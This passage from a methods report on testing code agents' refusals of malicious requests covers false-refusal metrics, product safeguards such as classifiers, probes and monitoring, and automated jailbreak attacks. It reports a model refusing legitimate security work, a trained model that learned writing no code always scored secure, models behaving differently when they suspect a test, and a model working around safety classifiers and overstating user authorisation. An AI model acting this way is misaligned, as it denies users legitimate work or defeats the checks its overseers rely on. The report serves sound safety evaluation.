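| Kassianik and colleagues | 39 hacking exercises | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |

The results for *SkillShield* come from single replies, not complete agent runs, but they show that the wording of security instructions affects the rate of false refusals. Instructions that named specific dangerous commands caused almost none. Broader principles drawn from earlier failures caused more, and one set made a Qwen3 model refuse 16.3% of the tasks.

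Saebo and colleagues, who provide the most detailed evidence, treated explaining a software flaw as safe and exploiting it as risky. Security experts rated demonstrations of a flaw, which fall between the two, by how much more work an attacker would need to do. For example, a demonstration that only crashes a program counted as safe, while one that lets the user run commands on someone else's machine counted as risky.

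GPT-6 Astra refused all the risky requests and 28% of the safe ones. It explained 425 of the 430 flaws but refused every demonstration, including the 157 that the experts considered safe. A rule of always explaining and never demonstrating would have given almost the same result. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the demonstrations the experts rated safer and only 75.8% of the riskier ones, so its refusals did not follow the experts' ratings either.

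Some of these "false" refusals are open to dispute. Two experts rating the same demonstration agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. A tester should therefore report results separately for the requests on which all raters agreed. The refusals also reflect the products more than the models, since the providers' filters or automatic switches to another model caused 99.5% of the refusals from the seven OpenAI and Anthropic models.

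False refusals can have serious consequences. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leading commercial agents refused to help Hugging Face with important defensive work. According to Saebo and colleagues, the company switched to models it could run itself.

### How refusing everything wins

Suppose a tester compares two agents using 200 harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones that resemble them. (These numbers are also invented.)

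| | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that refuses everything | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 0 |
| Agent that distinguishes | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 0.8 |

A test with only the harmful requests would rank the useless agent first. The combined score, which Saebo and colleagues call refusal quality, corrects this:

Refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

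An agent that refuses every request scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that accepts every request also scores 0, as does one that randomly refuses half of the malicious requests and half of the harmless ones. An agent scores above 0 only if it refuses malicious requests more often than harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues encountered the problem when they trained their model by rewarding it for code without security flaws. The model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. They then gave the full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal without code, so that refusing still earned more than writing dangerous code.

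A combined score can also hide important differences. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost identical scores for refusal quality, at 0.555 and 0.554. But Sol refused every risky request, while Opus 4.8 accepted more of both the risky and the harmless requests, and completed 21.6% of the risky ones that the researchers could check. A bank and a team of security researchers might reasonably prefer different agents, so testers should always publish the rates for risky and harmless requests separately.

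### When the answer depends on who is asking

A request to break into a website is legitimate when it comes from the site's owner but not when it comes from a stranger. The agent can't check who is asking, just as it can't check the professional pretexts in ASTRA, so neither refusing nor helping is right for every user.

Saebo and colleagues tested how much a user's explanation matters by adding different introductions to the same 50 problems. In one, the user claimed to be a student working on a university assignment. This made Claude Opus 5.5 accept fewer safe requests (27 of 73, down from 39) and GPT-5.6 Terra refuse fewer risky ones (16 of 77, down from 42). The introductions made little difference for three other models.

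A provider can also check a user's identity. Kassianik and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the hacking exercises before and after their account passed a verification check by OpenAI. Before verification, the model refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved 9.4% of the exercises. Afterward, it solved 87.2%. Verification probably explains such a large rise, but it wasn't the only change. The runs were on different dates, and the scores of all three GPT-5.6 models on the defensive questions fell by more than 12 points, which verification alone doesn't easily explain.

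The tester should keep requests that depend on the user's identity separate from the main test, and write down what the agent should do given what it can know. For some of these requests, the best response may be to ask for evidence of permission. The tester should also use the same account for every run.

### When a model recognises the test

A refusal test often looks artificial. The folder may be named with a number, the customers may be obviously invented, and the code may contain a placeholder to fill in. A model that recognises these signs might refuse more often than it would for a real user, or less often because nobody can be harmed in a test. Either way, the results would be a poor guide to real use.

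Saebo and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence. One of their introductions told the agent that it was taking part in a benchmark. All the introductions, including this one, led Opus 5.5 to accept fewer safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra to refuse fewer risky ones. The same sentence about a test may therefore make one agent more cautious and another less cautious.

But the experiment can't show that recognising a test caused these changes. The introduction also told the agent that the purpose was defensive and asked it to do its best, and either could affect the outcome. The agent was told about the test, which is different from working it out for itself. And the providers' filters caused most of the refusals, so the introduction may have influenced the filters more than the model.

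A tester can investigate this more directly by preparing two versions of each task, one with the usual signs of a test and one with realistic file names, a history of earlier changes and believable dummy data. The tester can then use McNemar's test to check whether the agent's behaviour differs between the versions. The tester can also search the logs for remarks about being tested, although an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

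### What to publish with the results

Young and Moody recommend that creators of new request collections decide and register their selection criteria in advance. Testers should do the same with their rules for questions, crashes and exclusions. The published results should then include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, any switches to another model and the account's verification status
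- the source and number of the requests, how many are variants of the same task, and how openly they state the harmful purpose
- the system prompts, sampling settings and reasoning settings in chat and as an agent
- the harness and its version, the tools, the files in the workspace, and the limits on network access and permissions
- the standard reply to questions, any automatic messages, and whether a refusal ended the run
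- the time limit, and the number of timeouts, crashes and reruns in each condition
- the number of attempts per request, with success rates for one attempt and for all attempts together
- the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates compared with human labels
- the four counts that match chat and agent results request by request, with an interval that accounts for variants
- the success rate on harmless tasks of equal difficulty
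- the false refusal rate on legitimate security tasks, with refusals by the model and blocks by safeguards listed separately

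## Testing the finished product with its safeguards

Companies that sell code agents usually add safeguards around the model, so what a customer can get depends on those safeguards as well as the model's own refusals. Anthropic, for example, sells one model as two products. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it. Testing the model alone should give the same refusal rate for both, but testing the products may give different rates because Fable can block a request that Mythos answers.

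### What surrounds the model

A product can add at least five kinds of protection, and each leaves different evidence:

| Addition | When it acts | What the tester should record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions | Before the model reads the request | The refusal rate with and without them |
| Classifiers | While the model reads or writes | Each block, and which model answers afterwards |
| Action review | Before a tool call runs | The blocked call, and what the agent tries next |
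| Account checks | Before the session | The account's verification status |
| Monitoring | During or after the session | Any warning, limit or suspension |

Safety instructions differ from the other four additions because the model still decides whether to refuse. If it refuses when given the instructions, that refusal comes from the model, even if it would have complied without them. The other four can stop a request that the model would have carried out.

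Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to test. A provider may look for patterns across many conversations and act days later, and the tester may never see the result. Monitoring can also disrupt the test. An account that sends 200 harmful requests in an afternoon looks like an attacker's, so the provider may restrict it halfway through, and the remaining requests are then tested under different conditions. Sending the requests in random order spreads the effect of a restriction across types of malware. The tester can also arrange the test with the provider beforehand, but if the provider then exempts the account from monitoring, the results no longer cover that safeguard.

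An agent may also interfere with its own safeguards. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Sometimes the model overstated what the user had authorised. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Still, a blocked call in the log doesn't prove the action never happened, because the agent may have found another way to do it.

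### What results with safeguards off and on can show

With the safeguards off, a tester can report how often a particular model in a particular harness declined a set of harmful requests. This figure shows how much protection remains if a safeguard fails, and it lets a developer compare the safety training of two models. But it doesn't show what a customer could obtain with the safeguards on.

With the safeguards on, a tester can report how often a customer with a certain type of account got harmful code on certain dates. This doesn't show how the model would behave alone, because a classifier may stop a request before the model can refuse it. The result can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because the company can change a classifier at any time.

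Testers need both results for the same requests, because separate rates don't show how far the two kinds of protection overlap:

Share that gets past both = share the model accepts × share of those requests that the safeguards miss

Suppose a model declines 180 of 200 harmful requests and accepts 20. The safeguards, tested separately on the same requests, flag 190 and miss 10. If the safeguards' misses are independent of the model's decisions, about one request gets past both, or 0.5% of the total. But the safeguards may miss the same requests that the model accepts, perhaps because both fail to recognise a well-disguised purpose. In the worst case, all 10 get through, or 5% of the total. The combined failure rate could therefore differ tenfold with no change in either separate rate.

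Usually only the developer can test the same model with and without its safeguards, because outsiders can't switch off a company's classifiers. Using a model through its programming interface removes the product's instructions but may leave other safeguards in place. Account verification can loosen some of them, as it apparently did for GPT-5.6 Sol in the hacking exercises described earlier, but the tester may not know exactly what changed.

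### A safety instruction for the agent

Saha and colleagues could make such a comparison because they controlled the harness. Their safety check was a short passage in the agent's system prompt. They tested it in JAWS-Bench's many-file workspace on five models from 2024 or 2025, each from a different family.

With the instruction, compliance fell by about 19 to 43 points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B, but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. Mistral Large's rate fell the most, from 75% to about 32%. GPT-4.1 had complied on 97% of the projects without the instruction, so even a 43-point fall would have left it complying on more than half.

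The instruction added no information about the projects. If the additional refusals were genuine, the four models could recognise many of the malicious projects but had not acted on the danger until the instruction told them to look for it. Qwen3-235B may have skipped the inspection, or inspected the files and seen nothing wrong. The logs could show which happened.

The JAWS-Bench judge counts an unfilled gap as a refusal, so some of the new refusals may have been failed edits. The logs could also show how many were.

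A bigger omission is that Saha and colleagues tested the instruction only on malicious projects and report no false refusal rate. Its wording is broad, telling the agent to refuse if completing the task could create a security risk. A cautious model could apply that to a password checker or a script that deletes old backups.

Even if the instruction raises false refusals only slightly, it can block far more honest users than attackers. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 tasks, 10 of them malicious. A 43-point fall in compliance prevents about four of the malicious tasks. If the instruction also makes the agent refuse an extra 1% of the harmless tasks, it turns away about 100 honest users. Stopping four serious attacks could justify that, but a company needs to know both numbers to decide.

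More specific instructions might reduce false refusals. *SkillShield* describes each category of attack by what the attacker wants, how an agent can recognise it and why it is harmful. The signs of an attack have to apply whether the request arrives as code, a summary, a list of steps or an unfinished function. The explanation of the harm should help the agent deal with variants of the attack that the instructions don't mention. But the results on false refusals showed that wording matters, so testers should repeat the harmless controls for each version of the instructions.

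### Checking each step

An inspection at the start can miss a purpose that becomes clear only as the work proceeds. Xu, Feng and colleagues at Purdue University studied requests of this kind, which describe a series of legitimate-looking operations without revealing what they achieve together. They published the study, *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, at the ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems in May 2026.

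They built a dataset of about 2,200 requests. Their system divided cybersecurity into a hierarchy of areas and generated requests for each, leaving out any explicit statement of intent. A panel of language models then checked that the requests were still harmful. The researchers describe the dataset as broader than existing cybersecurity benchmarks, with better-hidden intent.

The dataset resembles the ASTRA corpus but is probably separate, so testers should treat the two as different collections. Three of the new study's four researchers also worked on ASTRA with Xu and colleagues, and ASTRA divides its subject in a similar way. But the ASTRA corpus has 1,995 requests, most of which give a professional reason for the work, and the new study's abstract doesn't mention ASTRA.

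Xu, Feng and colleagues tested nine agents on the new requests in OpenHands. The agents' safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. The researchers also compared refusal based on the request alone with a guardrail that checked each step. The guardrail detected significantly more harmful cases but still missed a "non-trivial fraction" of them. The abstract does not give the rates.

Checking each step an agent takes might help when the request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds recent documents, compresses them and uploads them to a server. This could be a backup program or a tool for stealing files. While working, the agent might add a feature that hides the upload from the computer's owner. A guardrail that checks the agent's actions can detect this feature, even though the request didn't mention it. The guardrail needs the earlier steps as well as the current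 one, because compressing a folder looks innocent by itself.

Repeated checks also give the guardrail several chances to detect the same danger. If a run has five suspicious steps and the guardrail has an independent 30% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice, a guardrail that misinterprets the project at one step will probably do so again at the next, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

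The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a guardrail wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless actions, it will stop 22% of harmless runs with 50 actions each (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), again assuming independent errors. That could make the agent very annoying to use. The abstract reports only the gain in detection, so a tester considering such a guardrail should measure false alarms per run.

A guardrail that detects malware only after the agent has saved it has not prevented the harm. Testers should therefore also record the step at which the guardrail intervened and what was in the workspace by then.

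### Imagining the consequences first

Xu, Feng and colleagues also tested a less resource-intensive alternative called a dry run. Before acting, the model works through the actions it would take and their plausible consequences, without running anything on the computer. The dry run achieved a "meaningful portion" of the per-step guardrail's improvement in detection.

For the file-uploading program, a dry run might show that the documents would leave the computer without the owner noticing. The model could then decline before writing any code. This avoids late detection and needs no separate guardrail to read every action.

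A dry run still depends on the model's ability to predict its own work. If the model simulates an ordinary backup program, it will have no reason to refuse, even if the finished program turns out differently. The model also can't predict everything it will find in the files or the output of its tools. Some facts, such as whether the user owns the documents, may not appear in either the simulation or the real run.

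In a dry run, the model that will do the work first simulates the consequences, so testers should record any resulting refusal as the model's own. If a separate guardrail stops the run, they should record a block. Testing the dry run, the guardrail and both together on the same requests would show whether they catch different cases.

### Anthropic's results for Claude Code

Some developers test their own code agents with malicious requests. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a test in Claude Code with 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, which were harmless or had both good and bad uses. The malicious prompts asked for things like malware and software for spying on someone without consent. The permitted ones included testing websites for security flaws. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times on each model, with Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt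 but without the finished product's additional safeguards.

The table also shows a separate test on 112 malicious tasks in which the models operated a computer.

| Model | Claude Code: malicious prompts refused | Claude Code: permitted prompts assisted | Computer use: malicious tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
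| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

In Claude Code, Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 100 of its 610 malicious runs, compared with about 59 for Mythos 5.1. But the runs aren't independent, because each prompt appears ten times. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the 610 runs provide as much information as about 111 separate prompts. The margin of error for Mythos 5.1 would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. The differences of less than half a point between Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are too small to distinguish those models, but the gap to Opus 5 may be real. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the results for each prompt.

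Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious prompts in Claude Code but the most in computer use. The two tests used different tools and different requests, with the computer-use tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. A separate automated audit in the same card found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. The Claude Code result is therefore weak evidence for a general ranking of the two models, because they rank differently in these other tests.

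A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often. In the September table, Sonnet 5 helped with the smallest share of permitted prompts. Opus 5.5, by contrast, had the lowest refusal rate as an agent and the highest rate of helping with dual-use and harmless security tasks, according to its system card. But Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5's refusal rate while helping with 99.0% of the permitted prompts, so a model can refuse malicious requests at a high rate without refusing many legitimate ones.

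Anthropic's description of the Claude Code test leaves out details needed to interpret the results. Anthropic doesn't explain how a judge labelled the runs or how accurate the labels were, and it doesn't separate refusals before the first tool call from later ones. It also doesn't report how many of the runs without a refusal ended in harmful code, or whether that code worked, so the 9.7% failure-to-refuse rate is not an attack success rate (ASR).

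### Chat and agent results in the same card

The card also reports that in chat, without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.7% of 300 harmful requests about elections. That is about nine points above its refusal rate in Claude Code, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of giving the model tools, because the requests, instructions and scoring also differ. Some of the harmless responses may have safely answered part of the request rather than refused it.

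Sending the 61 malicious coding prompts to the model without tools would give a fair comparison. At ten attempts each, that would add 610 short runs, which is little work for a company that has already run the agent test.

The card does compare the same chat requests with and without a product's instructions. On requests that could encourage disordered eating, the share of harmless responses rose from 95.7% without a system prompt to 99.4% with the one used on claude.ai, so failures fell from 4.3% to 0.6%. In longer conversations about elections, 90% of responses were appropriate without the system prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The instructions helped a lot on one subject and made no clear difference on the other, so neither result is a good guide to how they would affect responses to requests for malicious code.

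Test conditions can change within a single chapter of a card, so readers also have to check them for each test. Anthropic ran the malicious-use tests on the model in its harness, without the extra production safeguards. In the prompt-injection tests that follow, a classifier could pass a request to an older model, as it would for a customer, so the setup was closer to the finished product.

### When a block leads to another model

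Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier mainly on long agent tasks because it considers these the most likely route to widespread abuse.

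On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, which may decline it, help with a harmless part of it or write the harmful code. The safeguard limits the user to the older model's abilities rather than Fable's. Because the classifiers blocked requests throughout all the hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help in cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 does.

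A product test should separate at least three outcomes for malicious requests: Fable refuses, Opus 4.8 refuses after a block, or Opus 4.8 complies after a block. Combining the first two fairly represents what the customer receives but hides which model refused. Counting every block as a refusal would make the product look safer than it is.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers on examples of cybersecurity misuse, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of them. This is encouraging, but a near-perfect score can't show where the remaining weaknesses are. The examples in the card were also separate from the 61 malicious Claude Code prompts. Rerunning those prompts with the safeguards on would show how many of the 59 unrefused runs the classifiers would have stopped.

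The classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic collected real cybersecurity sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Real sessions probably represent customers' work better than invented ones. But if the language model mistook an attack for defence, a correct block would count as an error.

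Anthropic's definition of a false positive may also be narrower than an outside tester's, because it covers only blocks that the classifier wasn't meant to make. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but its safeguards deliberately block the same search in compiled programs because attackers rely on that technique more often. A researcher with a good reason to examine a compiled program would count the block as a false refusal, while Anthropic would count it as the intended result. Testers therefore need to report which definition they used.

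### What the number of blocks can show

Companies sometimes publish how often their safeguards intervene instead of how well they work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Most customers don't do security or biology work, so a rate this low could mean that the safeguards block a small part of that work or nearly all of it. The rate also doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

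Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If customers sent similar requests to both versions, that can be true only if harmful requests made up at most about 40% of those that Fable 5.1 blocked. A test with labelled harmful and harmless requests could check the claim directly, but the total number of blocks can't, because it doesn't separate the two.

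Plain requests also don't test how well the safeguards hold up against a persistent attacker. In one of Anthropic's tests, a language model without safety training plays the attacker. It can make up to 400 calls to the protected model and learns which ones the safeguards block. An automatic check determines whether it has reached a specific harmful goal. This is a much harder test than a single request and reply, so the attacker's success rate belongs in a separate column.

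Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's severity scale, a critical jailbreak would be easy to find and use, work for many kinds of attack and greatly extend what the attacker could already do. The finding doesn't rule out methods that work for only a few tasks or take an expert to discover. Anthropic describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

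### Independent tests of products

Outside researchers have tested some finished products, though few of their studies measure the same thing. Kumar and Maple's experiment with a code editor's agent comes closest to a product refusal test, although its requests were not mainly for malware. Saebo and colleagues found that providers' safeguards caused nearly all the refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic systems, which a test with the safeguards off would not have shown.

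*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests 15 combinations of agent software and model in about 7,500 runs, all on harmless tasks. It measures whether agents do more than the user asked, such as collecting unnecessary passwords or deleting too much during a clean-up. A product could avoid all these mistakes and still write malware on request. The study still sets a useful example by fixing each agent's version and building a separate container for each combination, so that updates or leftover files couldn't affect the comparison.

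Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them. These tests can't replace a test of Fable with its classifiers. They may also poorly predict how the model behaves with real users, because suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in both versions' output than in that of any other recent Claude model.

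An independent tester without access to a product's internal controls can still test it through an ordinary customer account, using a private set of harmful requests and matching harmless ones. For each run, the tester would record the final files, anything the product blocked and which model answered. Repeating a fixed part of the set every month, and after each announced update, would show whether the protection had changed. If harmful output rises while the model version stays the same, the safeguards, the harness or the instructions may have changed, and only the company can say which.
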